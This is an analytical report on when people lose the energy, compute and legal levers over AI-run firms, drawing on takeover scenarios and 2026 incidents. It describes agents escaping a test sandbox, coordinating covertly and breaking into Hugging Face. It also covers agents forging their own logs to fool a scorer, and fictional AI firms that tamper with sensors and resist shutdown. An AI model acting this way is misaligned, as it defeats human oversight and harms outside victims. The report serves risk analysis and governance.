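# Points of no return for energy, compute and legal levers over an AI-run economy

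## The automated economy and the levers people hold over it

In an automated economy, AI systems and robots do most of the work and make most of the business decisions. No country has one yet. People who study the risks of AI take the idea seriously because companies have an ordinary commercial reason to automate, and because a company run entirely by software might keep doing things that its owners, its customers or the public want to stop. Such a company would still need electricity and computers and would still be subject to laws, so people seem to have at least three ways to stop it. Researchers worry that all three could stop working before anyone sees a reason to use them.

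Misalignment is a gap between what AI systems or AI-run firms pursue and what the people they affect or serve want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal fitted its training. Misalignment can be judged against the wishes of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters for companies because a firm can do exactly what its board wants and still be misaligned with the people who live downstream of its factories.

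Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. The same review also counts software, but hardware is the part that people can unplug or refuse to sell. A lever is a way for people to slow, stop or redirect AI-run firms. The energy lever stops a firm by cutting off the electricity to its data centres, factories and robots. The compute lever stops it by withholding new chips or switching off the ones it already uses, so that the software making its decisions no longer runs. The legal lever stops it when a court or regulator orders it to cease and officials, banks and suppliers carry out the order.

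AI systems physically need energy and compute. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and power. The list does not include law, which machines can run without. A court order stops a machine only if a person or device carries it out.

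### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the problem with a set of short stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" means that no single AI system or superpower dominates. The stories centre on what Critch calls a production web, a network of automated companies that can supply one another without outside input.

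In Version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software companies use it to build "management assistants". These analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software manage their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives, because companies that hold back fall behind. People still hold every lever at this stage because the firms depend on human workers, human-run banks and outside suppliers, but nothing has gone wrong, so nobody has a reason to use one.

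Then the more automated firms begin to trade with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies no longer need anything from other companies. One firm develops an "engineer-assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

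People start to lose the physical levers at this point, though Critch does not put it that way. Once the utilities belong to the web, anyone who wants to cut the power has to take it away from a supplier that is itself one of the automated firms. Critch does not mention a chipmaker. Presumably the precision manufacturers come to fill that role, and people keep the compute lever until those manufacturers can make the chips.

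The legal lever weakens next. Waiting for human-managed banks wastes time, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Regulators can see that the companies produce a great deal very cheaply but cannot work out how. Even board members cannot tell whether their firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity", and the flood of cheap goods makes harm hard to prove in court. The boards' unease is the first sign in the story that anyone might need a lever. By the time people in general are certain that the firms have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too bound up with basic needs for anyone to stop them. The firms no longer gain anything by pleasing people, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until humans cannot live.

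Version 1c restores the missing paper trail, but governments still fail to shut the web down. Banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, and regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries either relax theirs too or become less important. Some people see the danger and ask their governments to shut the web down and return to a human-centred economy, but the governments find no way to do this short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

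In 1c, many people know they need a lever while governments still have armies and laws, but the best chance to use one has already passed. It came when regulators were demanding reports and could perhaps have refused to let the firms expand. They let it pass because each country feared losing business to others. Because of better information, people became alarmed sooner, but in this scenario not soon enough.

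Critch wrote several versions to show that the details of who does what hardly matter. He calls a process of this kind "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler soon catches up. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the companies going. A lever that works on a single firm may therefore do very little to a web of them, because cutting the power to one company, or winning a lawsuit against it, leaves that pressure in place and a competitor takes over its customers.

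### A version with dates

Versions 1a and 1c give almost no dates, but Version 1d dates its events, which unfold much faster. Its main characters are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which in the story are programs that negotiate deals and earn a digital currency with little or no human management. Critch does not date the loss of each lever, so the third column below is inferred from the events he does date.

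| Time | What happens in the story | What people could still do | What people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | A fictional company launches a currency and free bargaining software; dozens of DAOs are at work by day 60 | Almost anything: the DAOs own no facilities | Nothing seems wrong |
| Days 60–150 | DAOs acquire computing resources from human companies, learn to predict human institutions and leak true information through anonymous news sites to win deals; by day 150 they deal with almost every major company | Refuse them compute, ban the contracts | Well-connected executives and some government agencies notice how much business now runs through DAOs |
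| Up to month 6 | Other DAOs copy the method; work begins on mines, factories and well-defended sites | Halt construction | The same few people, with no coordinated response |
| Months 6–12 | Robots and carpenters build free solar-powered homes, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000; automated farms offer free food | Stop the DAOs, at the price of the homes and the food | Some officials worry; the public is delighted |
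| Year two | Nuclear-armed states agree to disarm, some after visits from lethal drones; factories build more factories across the Earth | In the end, nothing | Over some months, people become certain that the DAO economy threatens them |

On this reading, the last easy opportunity to act comes before month six, and general certainty comes in year two at the earliest. Secrecy explains part of the delay, but officials who do worry also move more slowly than they would in a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good. Some homeowners also receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from backing regulation.

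### Stories and forecasts

Critch wrote these stories to show a mechanism, and he took no position on how fast it could play out in reality. They show that nobody in the chain has to intend harm and that each company can have a sensible reason for each step, but not that one step would lead to the next in practice. The facilities in the stories are "well-defended" because Critch made them so, and the firms drift away from human interests because he gave them objectives that would cause it. Several replies to his post challenged the assumption about objectives.

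Some of the steps have real counterparts. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No one planned the crash, which supports the claim that automated firms can do harm together without anyone deciding to. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, so it is also an example of a lever that worked. Their other comparison is the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, in part because oil companies interfere with regulation. But that industry has never been able to run without people, and it persists because of politics and the world's need for fuel.

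Later stories give calendar dates, but they too are scenarios rather than forecasts. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine robotics companies that by 2029 can mine and manufacture enough to keep producing their own robots, while legislatures split along party lines and pass nothing. They present these events as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Critch gave an actual forecast in *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech* (October 2024), where he put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI through automated industries, and dies out as a result, at about 50 per cent, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. His personal estimate rests partly on his impression, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, that between 1 and 10 per cent of AI developers would accept human extinction in the service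 of other goals. He asks readers to treat the estimate as a number they can change.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar worry without telling a story. It argues that if human customers account for a shrinking share of spending, markets may stop maintaining the supply chains people need to live, and that the economy could become too fast and complex for people to regulate. The argument doesn't depend on a secret plan or defended factories, but it does require human spending to shrink a very long way, which nobody has observed.

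### Three ways a lever can fail

Version 1a ends with the phrase "unable to stop them", which covers three different situations. A lever may no longer have any effect, as when a firm with its own generators keeps running after the grid operator disconnects it. A lever may still work but do too much harm to use, as when the switch that stops the firm also stops the water supply. Or a lever may work with tolerable harm, but nobody who holds it is willing to use it, perhaps because each government expects its rivals to profit from its restraint.

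The distinction between "no effect" and "too costly" already appears in policy writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on this distinction. If recovery would be impossible, a response plan is useless and the only remedy is to change the infrastructure beforehand. Planning for an emergency makes sense when recovery would be extremely costly but still possible. He also mentions the case in which people prove unable to decide collectively to switch the systems off, and classes it as an accident. It should be a separate category, because making the switches more effective or less costly to use would not solve it.

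The later literature focuses mostly on the harm a shutdown would do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and expects the harm from shutting AI off to keep growing as livelihoods come to depend on it. In a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automated systems run electricity, water, food distribution and manufacturing by the time the pattern becomes obvious, and a shutdown would mean immediate collapse. Earlier in the same scenario, governments sign agreements to limit automation, but the economies of the countries that keep to them shrink, which makes governments unwilling to hold back.

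How much harm people will accept from a shutdown depends on how sure they are that it is needed. Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling of the production web allows for an ending in which people physically shut it down, causing decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. That would be worth accepting to avoid extinction, but no government would consider it on a vague suspicion about some very productive companies. How long a lever remains usable therefore depends partly on how good the evidence is. Preparation matters too. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know in advance that the country can cope with it.

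A lever that no longer works is different, because certainty doesn't restore it. If firms generate their own power and make their own chips before anyone is sure, the proof will come too late to help. If they still depend on outsiders at that point, people can still decide whether to use the lever, though the decision will be a terrible one.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, break control down into sensing, deciding and intervening, and note that it can fail because indicators lag behind events, or because people are paralysed or act at the wrong moment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. In an automated economy, the question for each lever is whether the people who hold it come to believe they need it while pulling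 it can still stop the firms without more harm than people will accept. In all of Critch's versions, the lever is lost before people generally believe they need it. He built the stories that way, so they are not evidence of whether a real automated economy would follow the same order, or whether the order would be the same for electricity, chips and the law.

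## What a point of no return is

The point of no return is the last moment at which people can start a response and still succeed. Stopping an AI-run firm takes time, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong, convince the people in charge, get them to issue an order and wait for the order to work. People can therefore run out of time to use a lever that still works.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that people planning careers in AI safety should focus on the date when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their power to do so. That date might come years before the world economy grows fast enough to double in four years or anyone deploys a superhuman AI. Readers who wanted to know when AI would take over tended to picture the day AI systems hold political control of the world and a monopoly on violence,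 but a slow career plan could fail long before then.

He gives three examples. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers will soon have agents of their own. There is no time left to convince the rivals of the danger, so they will release their unaligned agents, and only another unaligned agent could oppose them. Their conquest might take years, but nobody can prevent it any more.

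In another example, weak and specialised AI systems have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the remaining example, AI systems are good only at persuasion, but they have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk from AI seriously.

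The example of AI spreading through the economy is closest to Critch's production web. In that example and the one about persuasion, every power switch and court could still work, but people would have lost the agreement they need to use them. Kokotajlo offers all three examples as illustrations and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, from the 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord was explaining his estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of losing its long-term potential this century. He counted extinction and permanent collapse, but also cases such as climate change, where people could pass the point of no return well before they feel the effects. He advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than on the time of the event. For an asteroid,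 that would be the last day on which launching a deflection programme, or starting to stockpile food, would still be enough.

### Catastrophes, tipping points and Collingridge's dilemma

Ord goes further and dates the existential catastrophe itself to that moment, when people lose their potential, rather than to when anyone dies. This definition is useful for measuring lost futures, but anyone who holds a lever has reason to distinguish the loss of potential from the deaths, because they may still be able to do a lot between the two. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an intervention can limit a catastrophe already under way as well as prevent one, and that people would need to know which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. Each outcome therefore has its own point of no return. A government that acts too late to avoid a year of blackouts and food shortages may still be in time to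 avoid extinction.

A tipping point is a threshold in the system itself, past which the system keeps changing on its own. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review of research on climate policy, describes a risk that the Earth could cross such a threshold and go on warming even as people cut their emissions. In an automated economy, the tipping point might be the month in which the firms' machines become able to maintain themselves and multiply without human help. Every government would face the same tipping point, but its point of no return would depend on how long it needs to respond. A government that needs a year passes its point of no return a year before the tipping point, while one that needs a week passes it only a week before.

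The point of no return also depends on the tool. According to Ord, none of the deflection methods researchers discuss would work on an asteroid ten kilometres across, which has a thousand times the mass of one a kilometre across. No launch date would be early enough to deflect it with those methods, but there would still be a last useful day to start storing food. So asking when AI passes the point of no return makes little sense without saying who would respond, with what, and to prevent which outcome.

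The oldest related idea comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which is rare. Evgeny Morozov discussed this "dilemma of control" in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) and quoted Collingridge's summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

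*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains how this comes about. At first, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to choose the right controls. By the time people have learned enough from experience, they and their institutions have adjusted to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct the controls.

Collingridge described a tendency and gave no date. The tendency might not hold for a technology whose harms show up early or that people can change quickly. With a point of no return, one can ask which of two dates comes first, and the answer may differ for electricity, chips and the law. His remark that late change is slow also applies here, because a shutdown order takes longer to carry out as firms become more entangled with the rest of the economy. That makes the deadline earlier, even if the lever lasts just as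 long.

### A deadline for each lever

The deadline is simple to write down. Count time in months from the start of the misaligned course. Let *L* be the month in which a lever expires, *D* the decision lag from believed evidence to an order, and *E* the execution time from the order to its full effect. Then, for that lever:

point of no return = *L* − *D* − *E*

The detection lag, *S*, is the time it takes decision-makers to get evidence they believe. The lever can help only if noticing, deciding and carrying out the order together take no longer than the lever lasts, so *S* must be no greater than *L* − *D* − *E*.

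The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a group of AI-run firms draws 10 per cent of its electricity from its own off-grid plants when its course becomes misaligned. Cutting the firms off from the grid stops working once that share reaches 80 per cent, which takes three doublings. Decision-makers need 18 months to believe the evidence, nine more to issue an order and six more to carry it out.

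| | Off-grid share doubles every 12 months | Off-grid share doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lever expires | Month 36 | Month 18 |
| Point of no return | Month 21 | Month 3 |
| Decision-makers believe the evidence | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| Order takes full effect | Month 33 | Month 33 |
| Outcome | Three months to spare | Fifteen months too late |

The officials act the same way in both columns, but they succeed in one and fail in the other because the firms build power plants at different speeds. They succeed only if the doubling time is longer than 11 months, so their margin in the slower case is smaller than it seems. Halving all three delays would let them succeed in the faster case too, with six weeks to spare.

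The lever still looks effective when the deadline for using it passes. At that point, the firms generate about 34 per cent of the electricity they use in the slower case (month 21) and about 14 per cent in the faster case (month 3). An energy minister who saw that the firms still depended heavily on the grid might reasonably conclude that there was plenty of time. Growth by doubling makes this mistake easy because most of the increase comes at the end, while officials' delays stay the same length.

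Real delays would not stay fixed like this. Evidence might come faster as the harm grew, and an emergency might speed up the decision, but dependence on the firms could just as easily slow it down.

Month zero is when the firms' course becomes misaligned, but they may have started building their power plants years earlier, while they were behaving well. If they can already run without the grid at month zero, *L* is zero or less and no response is fast enough.

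*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation a "state of vulnerability". AI systems in this state have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressures towards it, and would then have to keep the trigger from ever occurring. A lever can expire without anyone doing anything wrong, so a government that waits for signs of misbehaviour before protecting it may act too late.

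### From a date to a probability

Nobody will know *L*, *D* and *E* exactly in a real case. Climate researchers have a formal way of handling the same difficulty. In *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues estimated the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a target with a given probability. They fitted a simplified climate model with random variation to the results of a large set of full climate models, ran it many times for each starting year, and counted how many runs stayed below the target.

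Under a moderate policy that raises the share of renewable energy by two percentage points a year, a government could wait until 2040 to start and still have an even chance of keeping warming within two degrees. For a two in three chance the latest year was 2035, for 90 per cent it was 2026, and for 95 per cent it was 2022. With random variation switched off, the model gave 2038, so a government relying on that single figure would have started 16 years too late for a 95 per cent chance.

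The speed of the response mattered about as much. For a two in three chance of staying within the temperature limit, raising the renewable share by five points a year instead of two moved the deadline from 2035 to 2045, and a hypothetical policy that ended emissions at once moved it to 2051. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century moved the 2035 deadline to 2042. But for a 90 per cent chance of staying within 1.5 degrees, the moderate policy would have been too late even if it had started immediately.

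These results show why planners need to know more than a lever's expiry date. Climate policy has long used carbon budgets, the total amount of carbon that people can still emit before they miss a target. Aengenheyster and colleagues put the budget for two degrees at 424 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards, again for a two in three chance. That figure doesn't depend on how fast anyone can cut emissions, so a government can't use it alone to work out when to start. In the same way, an energy ministry that knows firms will be able to run without the grid in three years can't work out when to act unless it also knows how long acting takes.

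The uncertainty has the same effect in the invented example. Suppose officials think it equally likely that the off-grid share doubles every 12 months or every six. The point of no return is month 21 in the first case and month 3 in the second. A response that starts by month 3 works in both cases. One that starts after month 3 but by month 21 has an even chance of working, so starting in month 12, the average of the two deadlines, is no safer than starting in month 21. Officials who want better odds have to start by month 3, when they have no evidence of any misalignment. Greater safety therefore means acting on weaker evidence, with a larger risk of shutting down firms that were doing no harm.

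The climate researchers had two large advantages. They treated the danger as already known, so their calculation includes no detection lag, and they had dozens of detailed models to learn from. They still expected people to recognise only in hindsight that a temperature threshold had been crossed, because the real climate runs only once and its temperature varies from year to year.

Forecasts about AI rest on much less evidence. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasted asteroids with supervolcanoes. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can work out when it will hit using high school physics. Nobody has ever watched the build-up to a supervolcanic eruption, so if large amounts of magma started moving under Yellowstone, geologists might suspect that something terrible was coming but couldn't tell whether it would come in one year or in 70. Forecasts about an automated economy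 have the same problem, since there has never been one.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, places the point of no return at the moment when people would no longer have a realistic chance of stopping an AI that set out to wipe them out. This could be because the AI was able to do so immediately, or because AI controlled so much of the government or the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this point comes within three years of the arrival of AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, 50 per cent within ten years and 75 per cent within fifty.

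He calls the estimate a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine several other guesses. It does at least give a spread of possible dates, though the range, from three years to fifty, shows how uncertain the date is. He also sees a 50 per cent chance that, before AI reaches that point, some AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. In this report's terms, that is roughly a guess about whether *S* comes before the deadline, though frightened people would still have to agree on what to do.

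### When people could stop the firms but won't

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return from a "soft" one. AI systems pass the hard point when they can prevent people from turning them off. They pass the soft point when people could still turn them off but no longer want to, for instance because the systems are too deeply involved in the economy, the military or people's romantic lives. He thinks the soft point is likely to come first and be about as hard to reverse.

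A reader objected that it is strange to call a loss of political will a point of no return, because governments that don't want to restrict AI today might want to later. The reader imagined a collapse in the job market that brings opponents of AI to power in a democracy, or an authoritarian leader who decides that superintelligence has to be stopped. Alfour replied that he meant a more lasting loss, in which AI interests have captured institutions so completely that nobody is left with an independent will to govern.

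Alfour and the reader also disagreed about whether a single large country could still make banning superintelligence its priority and lead others. Alfour thought this had once been possible but had become inconceivable, while the reader thought it was still quite possible. Neither had a way to measure it. This is a general weakness of the soft point, because people can test whether a switch works but can only guess whether a government would be willing to use it.

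The objection is partly right, but a lever can still expire while governments lack the will to use it. Take the slower case in the invented example, where the firms can do without the grid from month 36 and an order takes six months to carry out. If governments lose interest early on and recover it in month 28, they can still carry out the order by month 34. If they recover it in month 33, the order takes full effect in month 39, three months too late. The decision lag keeps growing while the will is missing, and the outcome depends on whether the lag ends before the physical deadline. A soft point becomes permanent if a hard one arrives in the meantime or if, as Alfour fears, nobody is left who could change their mind.

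If a shutdown would cut off a country's water and food, even a new government willing to order one would face the same famine. It could regain the lever only by building other ways to supply people, which might take years. Chin and colleagues argue that people may be able to recover from a loss of control, but only if they have systems that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild at every level that matters to them. Without such systems, a soft point of no return is much closer to a hard one.

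Researchers disagree about whether "loss of control" should cover situations that people can recover from. Stix and colleagues compared definitions and found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, whereas several expert reports describe a loss with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues' own scheme has a middle category for events that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and most soft points would belong in it.

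### Gradual loss and several deadlines

Kokotajlo ends his essay with the caveat that people might gradually lose influence over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, there may be no single day when it was lost. One could argue further that people have been losing influence over AI since the first computers, so looking for a single point is a mistake.

In the climate figures, the chance of staying below two degrees falls gradually, from 95 per cent if action starts in 2022 to 50 per cent if it starts in 2040, with no sudden drop in any year. The date of the point of no return therefore depends on the lowest probability people are willing to accept. A point of no return for AI-run firms would depend on a similar choice, measured against whatever influence people still have today.

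The date is more useful when the chances fall steeply. If they drop from 90 to 10 per cent within a few months, for example because the firms buy the last independent power company, people with quite different attitudes to risk will agree on roughly when to act. If the chances slip by a few points a year, the date depends almost entirely on the probability someone picked as the cutoff. It would then make more sense to ask how much each year of delay lowers the chances than to argue about when it will be too late. Slow decline may also be more dangerous, because waiting doesn't look unreasonable in any single year.

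Each lever has its own deadline, and the overall deadline depends on whether each lever can work without the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the legal lever has its point of no return in month 12, energy in month 21 and compute in month 30. If any one of them could stop the firms alone, people have until month 30. But a grid operator may refuse to disconnect a customer without a court order, and a chipmaker may refuse to break a contract without one. If both refuse, month 12 is the deadline for all three levers, even though people still control the cables and the chip factories.

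Using one lever can also change how long another lasts. A government that withholds new chips in month 10 may not stop the firms, but it could slow their growth, and therefore the building of their private power plants, so that the energy lever lasts longer. Restricting chips can also shorten the life of the energy lever, because it gives firms a reason to build their own power supply sooner, before anyone restricts that too.

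## How long it takes to see misalignment and decide to act

The officials in the invented example needed 18 months to believe the evidence and nine more to issue an order. Nobody can yet measure those delays for an automated economy. But several incidents in 2026 showed how long AI companies took to notice what their systems had done. Older industrial hazards give some idea of how slowly governments act on evidence they already have.

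Evidence of misalignment can become visible in stages. At first there may be a trace that nobody has read, such as a line in a log or an odd entry in a company's accounts. Someone may then read it without understanding what it means. Later, the company that built the system may come to believe that the system is misbehaving, and after that a government may too, usually because the company or a victim has told it. The last stage is common knowledge, in which governments, companies and the public all believe the evidence and know that the others believe it. Even a government that is certain of the danger may do nothing until then, because it can't tell whether its rivals are convinced enough to stop as well.

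The detection lag ends when the people who hold a lever believe the evidence, so it can end at different times for different levers. A company can switch off its chips as soon as its managers are convinced, but a minister who could order a power cut has to wait until the news reaches the government. Reaching common knowledge usually takes up part of the decision lag.

### A failure that never shows up in the measurements

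In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which evidence of misalignment eventually stops reaching people. It resembles Critch's stories about the production web, which came out shortly before it. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal people train a system to pursue is the one they want. In Christiano's story, the systems do roughly what their training rewarded, and the trouble comes from what people chose to reward.

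The scenario begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and design new factories and the robots inside them. Automated funds invest based on complicated forecasts and audits written by other AI systems. Investors don't know whether the boom is a bubble, but they can see enormous solar farms going up. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like, and their priority is to keep the boom moving as fast at home as in China.

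Soon people no longer understand what the robots in a factory are doing or why one design is better than another, so they judge the work by its results, such as whether Amazon pays its shareholders and whether American cities survive in war games. Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

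People fix each of these problems. They penalise a system whenever a fraud comes to light later, check on cities by satellite, audit the auditors and watch the auditors' offices on camera. The fixes work, and AI systems learn to avoid doing anything that people will eventually discover. For a long time, the easiest way to do that is to behave well. But the training rewards an absence of bad reports, and as the checks improve, people have less and less reason to notice that bad events can happen without being reported.

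As the economy grows, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI assistants brief them. Theft, kidnapping and extortion by drone start to threaten cities, so governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable to the drones' owners. The rules succeed, but they depend on cameras and records that machines build and maintain. Countries sign treaties that nobody fully understands, and because no one is dying, people conclude that the treaties work.

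For part of this period, people could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is happening. Many of them are frightened, and Christiano compares them to passengers on a train already moving too fast to jump off. But a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can show it good forecasts of this. Meanwhile, people move into beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

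Warnings gradually become less useful. At first, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the explanation. Later, nobody can tell real dangers from invented ones, because a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some. When people investigate a complaint, some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't work out what most of the machinery is for.

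In the end, the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows it. Machines tamper with the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centres and feed them only good news indefinitely. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The experts aren't surprised, and they can't point to a single event they could have prevented had they known about it. In the earlier formula, *S* never ends, so no lever could last long enough.

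Christiano didn't present this story as the most likely future. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He guessed that the world would take between three and 30 years to go from slightly weird to unrecognisable. In the story it takes about three, and he thought a much slower change would be considerably less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

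One reader asked why no AI inspector would earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano replied that if AI systems could explain such dangers clearly, people would train some of them to do so. The story therefore works only if the plan doesn't look bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, and he said this was one way it was gloomier than what he actually expected. He also doubted that society would be as competent and united as it is in the story. He could imagine AI systems openly committing fraud and theft much earlier, until the mechanisms for correcting them broke down. In that case, officials would at least have evidence of specific crimes, with victims and dates, while the levers might still work.

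### How long companies took to notice in 2026

The real incidents of 2026 were far smaller, and people discovered them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give the dates.

In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they could install software from an internal package store, and the store could reach the internet. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to get online. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw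 an agent using the store as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test run and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Security staff found signs that an intruder had administrator control, took the store offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents were back online with a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

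Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to begin shutting down the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys after the break-in, and its investigators had come across the same account. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

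Traces of the agents' behaviour had therefore existed for almost ten weeks, and staff had noticed some of them eight weeks before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. Most of the delay came between staff noticing these traces and anyone in charge understanding them. The activity in May came from different runs, so nobody could have predicted this break-in from it, but it did show agents contacting one another and getting online against the rules. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

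OpenAI also states that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is at least eight days before the alert of 19 July. The monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out, and OpenAI hadn't been running them on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is weaker evidence that the monitors would detect unfamiliar ones. Someone also has to take an alarm seriously, which did not happen on 27 June. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when staff must pause a run.

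The records were hard to read. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

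Some of the agents had also worked out how to forge parts of their own records. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had run one command while appearing to run another, though always on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive not OpenAI's staff but an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The forgeries would still have misled anyone who relied on the records. This is a minor, real example of the sensor problem in Christiano's story.

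METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so the dates of discovery come from the company, and other accounts differ. IANS Research's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters's sources, OpenAI discovered the incident on 16 July, four days before the date OpenAI gives. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters's sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about the attack. California has since sued OpenAI, and the case may reveal more about who knew what and when.

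OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest to April. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. In one case, a public software registry had automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but nobody connected the package with Claude until Anthropic's review.

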